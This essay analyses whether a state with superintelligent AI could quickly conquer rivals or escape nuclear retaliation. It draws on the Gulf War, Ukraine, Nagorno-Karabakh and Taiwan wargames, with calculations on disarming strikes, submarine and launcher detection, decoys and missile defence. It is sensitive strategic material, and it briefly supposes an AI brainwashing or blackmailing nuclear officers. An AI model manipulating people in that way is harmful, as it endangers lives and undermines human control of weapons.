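On 26 February an American cavalry regiment came upon a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, during a sandstorm. One American troop, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles, destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The American tanks had thermal sights that worked through the blowing sand. But the Iraqis had also left their tanks exposed by piling sand around them instead of digging them into the ground. The mounds gave away their positions and provided no protection, and American crews saw their shells pass through both the sand and the vehicle behind it. Iraqi outposts sent no warning, and some Iraqi crews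 mistook the first explosions for an air raid and ran to their shelters.

Biddle argues that neither technology nor skill alone can explain the result. Most of the US Marines' tanks dated from the 1960s, yet the Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army. In exercises in California, American units with modern tanks usually lost to a highly trained force simulating the same Soviet-designed tanks that the Republican Guard used. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997), he reports that American losses rose about tenfold when computer simulations removed some of the coalition's technological advantages. He expects that without the Iraqi mistakes, coalition casualties would have been at least as high as analysts predicted before the war.

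The political scientist Daryl Press replied that either better technology or better skill alone would have been enough. He pointed to a battle near Kuwait's Burqan oil field, where Marines with older equipment beat back an Iraqi attack without loss. Biddle answered that defending is easier than attacking prepared positions, and most of the coalition's ground battles were attacks on such positions. They agree that bombing alone does not explain the victory, and Press calls air power "neither sufficient nor necessary" in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*.

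Few people had expected the coalition to lose, so Biddle's argument is about why it won with so few casualties. It does not refute Aschenbrenner's claim that a large technological gap can decide a war. It is a stronger objection to his claim that a state with superintelligence could destroy a rival's military power without significant casualties, because keeping casualties low may also depend on the rival's mistakes.

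AI could change how often armies make mistakes and how much those mistakes matter. An attacker's AI could find every badly hidden unit along a front, while a defender could use even a weaker model to raise the alarm when an outpost stopped reporting. Some precautions that Biddle recommends have also become less effective. Enough solid earth will protect a tank from another tank's shells, but a small drone can fly over the earth and hit the tank from above.

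### Russia's ten-day plan

In February 2022 Russia tried to defeat Ukraine, a much larger country than Kuwait, in much less time than the coalition took. Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues studied the Russian plan in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), a report for RUSI, a British defence research institute. According to LB.ua's summary of their findings, *Russia supposed to annex Ukraine by August 2022* (2022), Russia meant to complete the invasion in 10 days and annex the country by August.

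Orders that Ukraine captured from retreating Russian troops give more detail about the plan. RUSI's *Ukraine war* (2022) reports that Russia planned to open the war with a massive wave of missile and air strikes on military targets, and had lists of people to kill, intimidate or recruit. RUSI's *Russia’s vicious tactics in Ukraine serve only to further expose its weakness* (2022) adds that the strikes would spare power stations and railways, because Russia needed them for the occupation. Russia's security services would eliminate Ukraine's leaders, while special forces and airborne troops seized power stations, airfields, the central bank and parliament.

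CCW's *The First Phase of the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (2022) infers that Russia meant to secure Kyiv in two days and present the West with a fait accompli. It bases this on material that a Russian state news agency released by accident.

Russian deception drew Ukrainian forces away from Kyiv and gave the attackers a 12-to-1 advantage north of the city, well above the 3-to-1 ratio that armies traditionally want for an attack. But Russia had kept the invasion plan so secret that its own units were not ready to carry it out. Many soldiers learned only hours beforehand that they were going to war, and they drove towards Kyiv in long columns as if they expected little resistance.

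On the first day of the 2022 invasion, Russian helicopters landed troops at Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv, so that transport planes could bring in reinforcements. Ukrainian shelling and counterattacks kept the planes from landing. The columns coming by road ran short of fuel and became easy targets for small Ukrainian teams. *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, a report by the Washington research organisation CSIS, attributes Russia's failure to poor planning, bad logistics, low readiness, Ukrainian resistance and Western aid. Russia had withdrawn from the Kyiv region by early April. It did better in the south, where its troops advanced from Crimea against thin defences and took the city of Kherson within a week.

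AI could have helped Russia with some of these problems. Planning software could have predicted where the columns would run out of fuel. An attack by autonomous machines could be much easier to keep secret, because commanders could load the plan an hour beforehand and the machines would need no rehearsal. But Russia also assumed that Ukraine would soon stop resisting, and better logistics would not have made that true.

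### Azerbaijan's two victories

Azerbaijan's offensives in Nagorno-Karabakh were more successful, though the one in 2020 took 44 days. Turkish-made armed drones and Israeli-made drones that crash into their targets destroyed many tanks, guns and air defences. Many of the Armenian air defences dated from Soviet times and were poor at detecting small aircraft. Azerbaijani troops still had to take the ground. They advanced fastest over the flat land in the south, and light infantry decided the war by climbing to the hilltop town of Shusha and capturing it. Azerbaijan reported about 2,900 of its own soldiers killed.

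In September 2023 Azerbaijan took the rest of the region in about a day. It had already blockaded the area for nine months. Armenia's army stayed out of the fighting, and Russian peacekeepers did not stop the attack. The defenders' isolation therefore contributed more to the quick victory than drones did.

Ukraine in 2022 was more than a hundred times as large as Nagorno-Karabakh and could get weapons and supplies across its western borders. Azerbaijan's wars are good evidence that better technology can help a stronger state seize a small territory, but they provide much less evidence about conquering a major power.

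### Whether AI and drones favour the attacker

Drones helped Azerbaijan take territory, but Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, also credits them with helping Ukraine stop Russian advances. He guesses that once more than one state has AGI, the technology will favour defence in conventional war. Attackers have to expose themselves by crossing ground to take territory, so they suffer more than defenders when both sides get better at finding and hitting targets. Attackers can also use better targeting to force defenders to take cover, but Fearon sees no reason why better targeting should help attackers more than defenders. He adds that defenders could control much more sophisticated mines.

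Weisiger thinks modern firepower makes it dangerous for attackers to gather troops in one place, as they must to start a breakthrough. Defenders can spread out under cover and give up ground to gain time. A perfect planner could find the route through such a defence with the fewest losses, but even those losses would be heavy. He also expects an AGI-run army to lose drones and other machines so quickly that its replacement rate would limit what it could do.

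The fighting in Ukraine supports both arguments. By 2025, drones had made it deadly to move vehicles within roughly 10 to 20 km of the front. Russian soldiers often advanced in groups of two or three, on foot or on motorcycles, which helped them slip between Ukrainian positions but left them too weak to exploit the gaps. Both sides used nets and jamming against drones, and both began to fly drones that trailed fibre-optic cables and so could not be jammed.

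Seth Jones and Riley McCabe of CSIS calculated in January 2026 that Russia's main offensives since early 2024 had advanced 15 to 70 metres a day. Guderian's tanks covered more than 30 km a day on their way to the Channel, over 400 times as fast as the quickest of the Russian offensives.

The opposing case is that Ukraine and Russia are too evenly matched to show what a large lead would do. James Lacey of the US Marine Corps War College describes a war in which one side has such a lead in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026). Thousands of swarms, each with thousands of drones, would attack at once. Some drones would draw fire so that others could locate the enemy's weapons. Further waves would destroy those weapons, blind the enemy's sensors and open corridors for missiles and aircraft. AI would run the attack faster than people could follow and would learn as it fought. Lacey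 thinks it might be ten times better at fighting by the end of the first day.

This would answer much of what Fearon and Weisiger say. Attackers can cross open ground fairly safely if nobody is left who can see and shoot them. Countermeasures such as nets and new jammers take weeks or months to design and distribute, so they would come too late if the main battle lasted a day. Lacey imagines both sides with AGI, but his scenario is most convincing if only one side has it. Fearon's prediction about defence explicitly concerns a world in which several states have AGI.

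Two episodes from the war in Ukraine give Lacey's view some support. In August 2024 Ukraine launched a surprise attack on Russia's Kursk region and jammed Russian drones. It took about 1,000 square kilometres within a week, according to Ukraine's commander-in-chief. In February 2026 SpaceX cut off satellite internet terminals that Russian units had been using without permission, and Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometres in five days. In both cases the attackers moved much faster than usual while the defenders could not fly or coordinate their drones properly. But neither attack led to a collapse. In early 2025, Russian drones made the main Ukrainian supply road into Kursk almost unusable, and Ukraine lost nearly all the ground it had taken there.

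Suppressing a whole front with a swarm would also take enormous numbers of drones. To keep 10,000 small drones in the air at all times, if each can fly for 30 minutes, an attacker would have to launch 480,000 a day. Lacey puts Ukraine's production at eight million a year, or about 22,000 a day, so if no drones came back, the attacker would use them up about 22 times as fast as Ukraine makes them. Reusable drones, or drones that land near their targets and wait, would reduce the number considerably. A stockpile could also support a short attack, but it would have to last until ground forces reached their objectives.

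Lacey himself does not expect swarms to end a war if the losing side refuses to surrender. Both sides might run out of drones and missiles before the war is over, and soldiers would then have to take and hold the ground.

Drones currently seem to favour the defender when both armies are equally advanced. An attacker with a large lead in AI might reverse that for a few hours or days. That could be enough to take a city near the border, but an attacker that first has to cross a sea would need much longer.

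### Taiwan

The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest. A ship at 15 knots could cross there in about five hours, but loading and unloading take much longer. Analysts usually count only about 14 beaches suitable for a large landing, and the sea is rough for much of the year. Taiwan has about 150,000 active troops and a much larger reserve. In Normandy in 1944, the Allies landed about 156,000 soldiers on the first day, including those who came by air, but they used nearly 7,000 ships and landing craft.

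Public estimates suggest that China's amphibious warships could land around 20,000 troops in a first wave. The table shows how many days China would need after the first landing to get 100,000 troops ashore using only these ships. It assumes that the ships unload safely every time and that Taiwan and its allies then sink a fixed share of them before the next trip. The loss rates are invented.

| Ships lost on each round trip | Round trip takes two days | Round trip takes one day |
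|---|---|---|
| None | 8 days | 4 days |
| 5 percent | 10 days | 5 days |
| 10 percent | 12 days | 6 days |
| 20 percent | Never | Never |

In the last row, each wave is a fifth smaller than the one before, so the total approaches but never reaches 100,000, however fast the ships travel. An AI that helped China destroy Taiwan's anti-ship missiles, cutting losses from 20 percent to 10, would therefore help more than one that only made loading faster.

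China could add civilian ferries, which carry far more than its warships. Most need a port or pier to unload, and Taiwan could wreck its ports before losing them. In 2025 China began testing barges that link up to form a temporary pier on a beach, but a stationary pier is an easy target. The same ships would also have to bring ammunition, fuel and food for the troops already ashore.

In published wargames, China has usually failed to conquer Taiwan quickly. Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran 24 games for CSIS simulating a Chinese invasion in 2026, and published the results in January 2023. In most of the games, American, Japanese and Taiwanese forces stopped the invasion, usually by sinking much of the landing fleet and leaving the troops ashore without enough supplies. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers. China won when Taiwan had to fight alone, but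 even then it needed weeks. In a 2022 game by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, neither side won quickly.

Neither side had superintelligence in these games, and some of their assumptions might not hold if one side had a lead in AI. Fearon accepts that a Chinese lead in targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He notes that those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and recommends making American missile forces harder to find by spreading them among submarines, bombers and mobile launchers. If China stopped the United States from intervening, the war would be more like the games in which Taiwan fought alone.

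AI could also shorten the time China needed to find Taiwan's missile launchers, clear sea mines with uncrewed boats, and plan and unload each ship's cargo. China would still have to contend with the width of the strait and rough seas, and shipyards would have to build any additional ships. Robots could replace some of the soldiers, which would save food and water, but the robots would also add weight and need power and spare parts.

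Taiwan and its allies could also use AI and drones against the landing fleet. Ukraine, with almost no navy, used missiles and explosive drone boats to drive Russia's fleet from the western Black Sea. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, has proposed filling the Taiwan Strait with thousands of uncrewed vessels and aircraft to delay an invasion for a month. Landing ships are large, slow and exposed on open water, so AI-guided weapons would find them much more easily than missile launchers in Taiwan's mountains and cities.

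## Escaping nuclear retaliation

An invader whose army crosses a border or a sea can still lose its own cities if the defender has nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a state usually had to beat an enemy's forces before it could devastate the enemy's population. Fearon, following Schelling, writes in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that nuclear weapons removed this requirement.

Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's. In the past, such a state would have needed a strong ally to survive a determined attack by a major power. Now it can deter an invasion alone, even though the United States has thousands more warheads. The example slightly overstates the effect of nuclear weapons, because North Korea also survived for decades before its first nuclear test in 2006, with China as an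 ally and Seoul within range of its artillery. But it does show that a huge economic advantage can achieve little against a nuclear-armed government, which is why Fearon doubts that an economic boom driven by AI would make conquest possible.

Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side tends to win, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side willing to accept more risk wins. If the attacker values conquest at 1 and nuclear war at −100, it will accept a risk of up to 1 percent. A defending government that values defeat at −50 and nuclear war at −100 will accept up to 50 percent, so it can outbid the attacker even while losing on the battlefield. If the two sides are fighting over an empty island worth only 0.5 to the defender, the defender will accept just 0.5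 percent, and the attacker may win. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a state's survival much better than they protect its outlying territory.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", where a state can subdue its rivals in other ways but still has to fear their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", where it no longer has to fear them. Better targeting, hacking and drone swarms might give a state subnuclear dominance, but conquering a nuclear power takes something close to a strategic monopoly.

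### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

If an attacker has an independent chance q of destroying each of a defender's N weapons, the chance that none survives is q^N. A submarine counts as one weapon, however many missiles it carries. With a 99 percent chance against each of 200 weapons, the attacker destroys them all only about 13 percent of the time, and on average two survive. The table gives the chance of complete success for other cases.

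| Chance of destroying each weapon | 20 weapons | 200 weapons | 600 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 99% | 82% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% | 55% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 98% | 94% |

An attacker who wanted a 99 percent chance of destroying all 200 could fail no more than about once in 20,000 attempts. By the break-even calculation given earlier, even a 99 percent chance would be barely enough if retaliation would do 100 times as much harm as conquest is worth.

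The attacker can improve its odds by aiming several warheads at each target. This has become much more effective against missile silos, whose locations are known. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance today. If the warheads succeed or fail independently, two give a 99 percent chance and three give 99.9 percent. Against 200 silos, adding the third warhead raises the chance of destroying all of them from 13 percent to 82 percent. Cold War planners could use at most two warheads per silo, because the first explosions would have destroyed any that arrived later. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, writes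 that better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem.

Accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller bombs. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of a bomb's explosive power, so a missile that lands twice as close to its target needs only an eighth of the power. American missiles have cut their miss distance to about a quarter since 1985, so a warhead with a sixty-fourth of the power can now destroy the same target. It can also explode in the air, which creates little fallout. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks that future accuracy could cut the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, and so weaken the moral restraint on leaders.

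All this applies only if the missiles are still in their silos. The defender may fire them while the attacker's warheads are in flight, and it keeps many other weapons outside silos.

The assumption of independence matters as much as the percentages. Suppose all 200 weapons depend on one command system, and the attacker has a 50 percent chance of disabling it for long enough to complete the attack. The chance that no weapon is fired back rises from 13 percent to about 57 percent. Because a shared weakness can help the attacker this much, the defender has good reason to use several kinds of weapons with different software and different ways to receive orders.

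But the attacker has shared weaknesses too. If one AI system picks all the targets and the defender has a 10 percent chance of having found a way to fool it, the chance of complete success is at most 90 percent, however many missiles the attacker buys. A shared failure can also leave far more weapons intact. If each weapon has an independent 99 percent chance of being destroyed, a typical failed attack leaves two or three. If every part of the attack depended on one thing that worked 99 percent of the time, the attacker would destroy every weapon in 99 cases out of 100 and none in the remaining case.

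### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are usually the hardest weapons to destroy, because the attacker first has to find them. Radar and light barely penetrate seawater, so navies mostly listen for sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other underwater. According to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean.

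People have predicted for years that this advantage will end. ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020) judged that it would probably disappear within 30 years. A 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, suggests that by the 2030s the sea may be as transparent to sensors as the sky became to radar, with AI combining data from ships, drones, satellites and fibre-optic cables on the seabed. Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, thinks superintelligence could locate even today's quietest submarines. Pimpale proposes a large constellation of radar satellites to detect the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface, plus laser satellites that could see down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Both would eventually lose track of a submarine, so he would also send underwater drones to follow it.

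Sanchez (2026) disagrees in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, the most thorough recent assessment. He examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without making a sound, can improve detection, and that the improvement is gradual. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. His study deserves more weight than ANU's forecast on methods engineers already know about, because it is newer and goes through the technologies one by one. It can't rule out a method that only a superintelligence would discover.

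A rough calculation shows how the size of the ocean affects the cost of finding submarines. If an underwater drone could reliably detect a submarine 5 km away, which is an invented and probably generous figure, it would cover about 79 square kilometres. Searching 20 million square kilometres would then take about 250,000 drones. They would cost $250 billion at $1 million each, or $25 billion at $100,000 each, which a great power could afford. So the search would become realistic if AI made such drones very cheap. But the drones would also need power for months at sea and a way to send reports through water, which blocks radio.

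Russian and Chinese submarines have less room. They stay mostly in nearby seas because American submarines could detect them on the way to the open ocean. The Barents Sea, where some Russian submarines patrol, covers about 1.4 million square kilometres, which by the same calculation would require about 18,000 drones. However, Russia protects these waters with aircraft, ships and attack submarines, and could add mines and sensors. Stefanick argues that new technology will do more to protect submarines than to threaten them, since a navy can install and maintain sensors much more easily near its own coast than near an enemy's. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

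The Cold War provides evidence for both sides. Lieber and Press write that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, so such submarines are not inherently invulnerable. But the Soviet Union responded with quieter submarines and better-protected waters. The United States also now has far fewer attack submarines for trailing, with 50 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

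The defender can cheaply confuse the attacker, for example by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon relays a more unusual suggestion from his colleague Andrew Lim to put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or China's Qinghai Lake, where no enemy navy could follow.

An attacker also has to destroy every submarine at about the same moment. Even with a 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it would miss at least one about 40 percent of the time, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute.

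### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also put nuclear missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels and under bridges and move at night or under cloud. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Sensors are now much better and include radar satellites that see through cloud, and AI can search their pictures much faster than human analysts. In a March 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Winter-Levy said that finding the trucks resembles other tasks AI already does well, since states have many photographs of them and know how fast they drive.

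A truck is hard to target because it keeps moving after a satellite has seen it. At 50 km per hour, it could be anywhere within an area of about 2 square kilometres after one minute, and about 220 square kilometres after ten. The area grows with the square of both the delay and the truck's speed, so faster analysis helps the attacker a great deal, and driving faster is an effective defence. Roads and hills limit where a truck can go, so the real areas would be smaller.

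Better analysis doesn't shorten the missile's flight time. Pimpale notes that a submarine could fire a missile on a low path that covers 2,000 km in ten minutes, but the truck can still move in that time. The attacker could send the missile new coordinates in flight, but Press explains that the United States deliberately avoids relying on such signals for its nuclear missiles, partly because an enemy might use the same channel to interfere with them. An attacker that wanted to hit moving trucks would have to accept that risk, destroy a wide area around each one, or already have drones nearby.

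Aschenbrenner imagines millions or even billions of mouse-sized drones slipping into the enemy's country and sabotaging its nuclear forces. Nothing in physics rules this out. But such small machines would have little range and power, and the attacker would have to deliver them across an enormous territory without the defender finding even one.

Bracken believes that AI, combined with hacked phones, drones and space sensors, can already track many mobile targets, including submarines and missiles (*An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, 2026). He compares this to American car insurers, which give customers a discount for installing an app that records their driving. The comparison works fairly well for the crew of a missile truck, who may carry phones against orders, as the guards of Iran's leaders did. But submarines fit it badly, because phones can't transmit from the deep ocean and nobody on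 board has agreed to be tracked.

### Decoys and the limits of computing

Defenders can also make the attacker's information worse by building dummy launchers, hanging netting over roads, or destroying satellites in a crisis. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) argues that AI is making misdirection more effective than observation, contrary to what American planners had hoped for decades.

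Edward Geist developed the argument in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). The cybersecurity scholar Herbert Lin, who reviewed the book, explains in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025) that Geist has two reasons to doubt that more sensors will reveal every weapon. First, some of the data will be false, and the attacker needs a theory about which data to ignore. It can't get that theory from the data alone, because the enemy may have tampered with any of it. The second reason comes from computer science. Many different arrangements of real and fake launchers could produce the same readings, and the computation needed to find the true one can grow faster than any computer's capacity, so the answer could come too late to help plan an attack.

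Lin accepts most of this but adds two qualifications. The mathematical results concern the worst case, and real battlefields may be easier. An approximate answer may also take far less computing than an exact one. The second qualification helps an attacker planning a disarming strike less than it helps an ordinary commander. A map showing 95 percent of the enemy's tanks would be excellent in a land battle, but an attacker who missed one missile submarine could lose dozens of cities.

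Suppose a defender mixes 100 real launchers with 900 dummies, and the attacker's AI mistakes a real launcher for a dummy 1 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of missing at least one real launcher. It can avoid this by striking all 1,000, but then it needs ten times as many warheads as it would to strike only the real ones.

Press is more skeptical of decoys, because AI is good at finding faint patterns in noisy data and improves with more examples. This is a serious objection to crude dummies. But the defender can test its dummies against its own AI and keep changing them until they work, while the attacker can't check its guesses without getting inside the defender's bases. Geist's mathematical argument doesn't prove that a disarming strike is impossible, since an attacker that followed every submarine from port would hardly need to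 solve the puzzle. His practical point, that the attacker has to work out what the defender already knows, is stronger.

### Disabling command and control

A state can't retaliate with nuclear weapons if nobody can order their use. The American nuclear command system contains more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not reach them. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to help disable nuclear command systems, though nobody outside government can judge this well. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could take over a warning system outright, but thinks AI could find flaws that would let the attacker confuse or delay one.

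Fearon proposes disconnecting these systems from outside networks far more thoroughly than states do today, and protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers, but adds that if that happened, nuclear weapons might not be among a country's five biggest problems.

Cutting off the defender's leaders may not prevent retaliation. A British submarine commander who concludes that an attack has destroyed the country opens a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may have ordered a nuclear response. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. If a defender has made such arrangements, losing contact with headquarters could itself trigger retaliation.

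A cyberattack would therefore be most useful for gaining time. If it delayed the defender's launch orders by an hour, the attacker's warheads would arrive while the defender's missiles were still in their silos. It would do little to stop retaliation from a submarine that could wait weeks before firing.

### Missile defence

An attacker that could shoot down the surviving missiles would not have to find every weapon beforehand. Suppose the first strike destroys each of 200 weapons with 96 percent probability, each survivor fires one warhead, and the defences stop 90 percent of those warheads. Each of the original weapons would then have a 0.4 percent chance of getting through, and the attacker would have about a 45 percent chance of escaping unharmed. Without the defences, the chance of escaping unharmed would be about 0.03 percent.

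Aschenbrenner expects automated factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its partners stopped about 99 percent of roughly 300 missiles and drones. Many were slow drones, and none carried a nuclear weapon. If 300 nuclear warheads had faced equally good defences, about three would have exploded.

Long-range missiles are much harder to stop. They travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and take less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In space they can release light decoys that look like warheads to radar. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Sensors are improving, and Press reports that new American naval radars are 35 times as sensitive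 as older ones, which lets a few ships protect a much larger area. He does not expect better sensors to make defences impenetrable.

Pimpale makes the best case that AI could make missile defense affordable. He supposes that a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defending side runs out of money first. If AI did most of the engineering, an interceptor might cost $100,000, a hundredfold cut, and a state could afford tens of thousands of them in orbit. But he expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware only about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and cheap decoys would then restore the missile's cost advantage.

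Pimpale's evidence suggests that even a tenfold cut in costs would be difficult. At two American rocket companies, he finds that research takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and office functions 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. To reach a tenth, the cost of building and launching the rockets would also have to fall by 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale argues that this is possible, because parts such as the cameras that satellites use to work out their orientation can sell for over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Mass production would help too. Still, interceptors in low orbit keep moving around the Earth, so most would be too far away to stop the missiles at launch.

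The defender can also avoid the interceptors. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and Fearon connects it to Russian worries about American missile defence. He adds that a state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Ukraine showed in June 2025 that weapons can be hidden inside a rival's territory when it attacked Russian air bases with drones concealed in trucks deep inside Russia. A state that relied on hidden bombs would run a serious risk of theft or accident, but it might prefer that risk to being defenceless.

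### Routes nobody has thought of

People who expect superintelligence to be decisive can reply that all these countermeasures address methods already imagined. Aschenbrenner mentions the possibility of remotely switching off all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, and Hendrycks and colleagues list "unknown unknowns" among possible superweapons. There is some historical support for this reply. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and twelve years later the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs.

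Fearon's Calvinball objection, that nobody can plan against unlimited powers, applies here. He adds that if superintelligence could do anything physics allows, racing to build it first would make little sense either, because no safeguards would be good enough to trust one's own government with it. This is a sound objection to basing policy on unlimited powers, but surprises are still possible. A government can reasonably think there is a 5 percent chance of an unforeseen breakthrough without knowing what it would be.

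The possibility that a superintelligence could find an unknown way to escape retaliation matters more to defenders than to attackers. A leader can't attack with a method no one has discovered, so unknown methods don't yet make an early strike rational for anyone. A defender can prepare for them in a general way by keeping several very different kinds of weapon, since one discovery is unlikely to defeat submarines, trucks, aircraft and buried bombs at once. If a superintelligence did find a method, the attacker would still have to trust it without a full test.

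Rapid AI progress could also weaken the defender's position. Winter-Levy and Lalwani believe that countermeasures will probably keep deterrence intact if AI improves gradually. If it improves faster than states can adapt, there may be periods when a nuclear force is vulnerable. A leading state might get better at analyzing data it already collects without its rival seeing any change. Filling the ocean with drones or the sky with interceptors, however, would take years, and everybody would notice.

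### Why partial success could still be dangerous

A state that used AI to destroy 90 percent of an enemy's nuclear weapons could still suffer horrifying retaliation from the rest. Most academic theorists think a rational leader will not attack if even a few warheads might get through in response. But American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and have built forces that could limit the damage. A leader who agreed, and who already expected a nuclear war, might be tempted to strike first even if a tenth of the enemy's weapons would survive.

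Fearon thinks a planned attack outside a crisis would remain unlikely, because it is hard to see what political gain would justify the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will fire first. By Schelling's reasoning, that fear would grow if AI made a disarming strike look even slightly more promising.

Countries that feel vulnerable can protect themselves in several ways, most of which make an accident more likely. One is launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. In 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to think and correctly judged it a false alarm. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an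 attack and respond, and new manoeuvring missiles could cut that to less than ten.

A government could also let junior officers fire without orders, or automate retaliation. AI Frontiers argues that no leader will hand this decision to a machine, and notes that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of it. Leaders rarely give up power willingly, so the argument is convincing in ordinary circumstances, but it is less convincing for a leader who expects to die in the first minutes of a war. That fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. People would also rely on AI long before the final decision. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that leaders under stress may trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment. It recommends that nuclear states give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would be very hard for a state that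 feared a disarming strike.

The safest response may be to build more weapons, though this is expensive. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each weapon, doubling the arsenal from 200 to 400 cuts its chance of destroying them all from 13 percent to about 2. China kept a small and rather vulnerable arsenal for decades but is now expanding it, and has about 600 warheads to America's 3,700. Pimpale warns that this response would fail if AI made each new missile cheaper to destroy than to build. Relying on larger arsenals also makes arms control harder, because every weapon a treaty removes is one fewer for an attacker to find.

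Small nuclear powers have the fewest options. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, reports the worry that such states might "go early and go massively" in a crisis, before they lose their weapons. Preparing to attack a small arsenal could therefore provoke its use, even if the attack was quite likely to succeed.

### Which countries nuclear weapons protect

A state with its own well-hidden nuclear weapons is the hardest to conquer. AI might let an attacker seize a disputed border area from it, but on the evidence available in 2026, trying to overthrow its government would carry a far higher risk of retaliation than a rational leader could accept. States with small arsenals and few places to hide them are less safe, and a large lead in AI would threaten them first.

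Allies that rely on another country's nuclear weapons, such as Japan, South Korea and most of Europe, have weaker protection, because the protector has to be willing to risk its own cities for theirs. President de Gaulle of France doubted that the United States would trade New York for Paris, and France built its own bomb. A fast conquest makes the protector's choice harder, because the ally may already have fallen by the time the protector decides, and nuclear retaliation would not bring it back. AI could also strengthen the protector's promise by helping it destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons. Lieber and Press argue that forces able to do this help the United States to protect its allies, since it would have less to fear from keeping its word. If the attacker had the lead in AI instead, the same reasoning would favour the attacker, which would have less to fear from the protector's retaliation.

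Most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector. If a nuclear-armed state attacked one of them, its weapons could discourage others from stepping in. Since 2022, fear of a nuclear war with Russia has helped to keep NATO troops from fighting in Ukraine, although it has not stopped NATO members from sending weapons and intelligence. A country without nuclear protection has to hold out until outside help arrives, so its survival may depend on how early someone notices that an attack is coming.

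## Warning time and what rivals can do

The chances of a rapid conquest depend partly on how early others detect the preparations. If an attacker's preparations are visible for twenty days before the attack and the defender needs ten days to bring its reserves forward, the defender's leaders have ten days to decide. AI could help an attacker hide its preparations or reduce them. It could also help the defender detect them, since it is good at searching thousands of satellite pictures for small changes.

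### What a rival could see

The table lists the main signs and how each would change if the leading state's advantage lay in software instead of new weapons.

| Sign | What a rival might notice | If the advantage lay in software |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Construction, new power lines, waste heat | Visible, but their purpose is hidden |
| Chip purchases | Orders, shipping records, shortages for other buyers | Visible, but they look like ordinary business |
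| Factories | New plants, imported machine tools, converted car plants | Mostly absent, because the state needs few new weapons |
| Changes in AI capability | New models, published results, unusually good hacking | Hidden if the developer keeps its best model to itself |
| Troop movements | Trains, ships, fuel depots and field hospitals near a border | Unnecessary for a cyberattack, but visible before most invasions |

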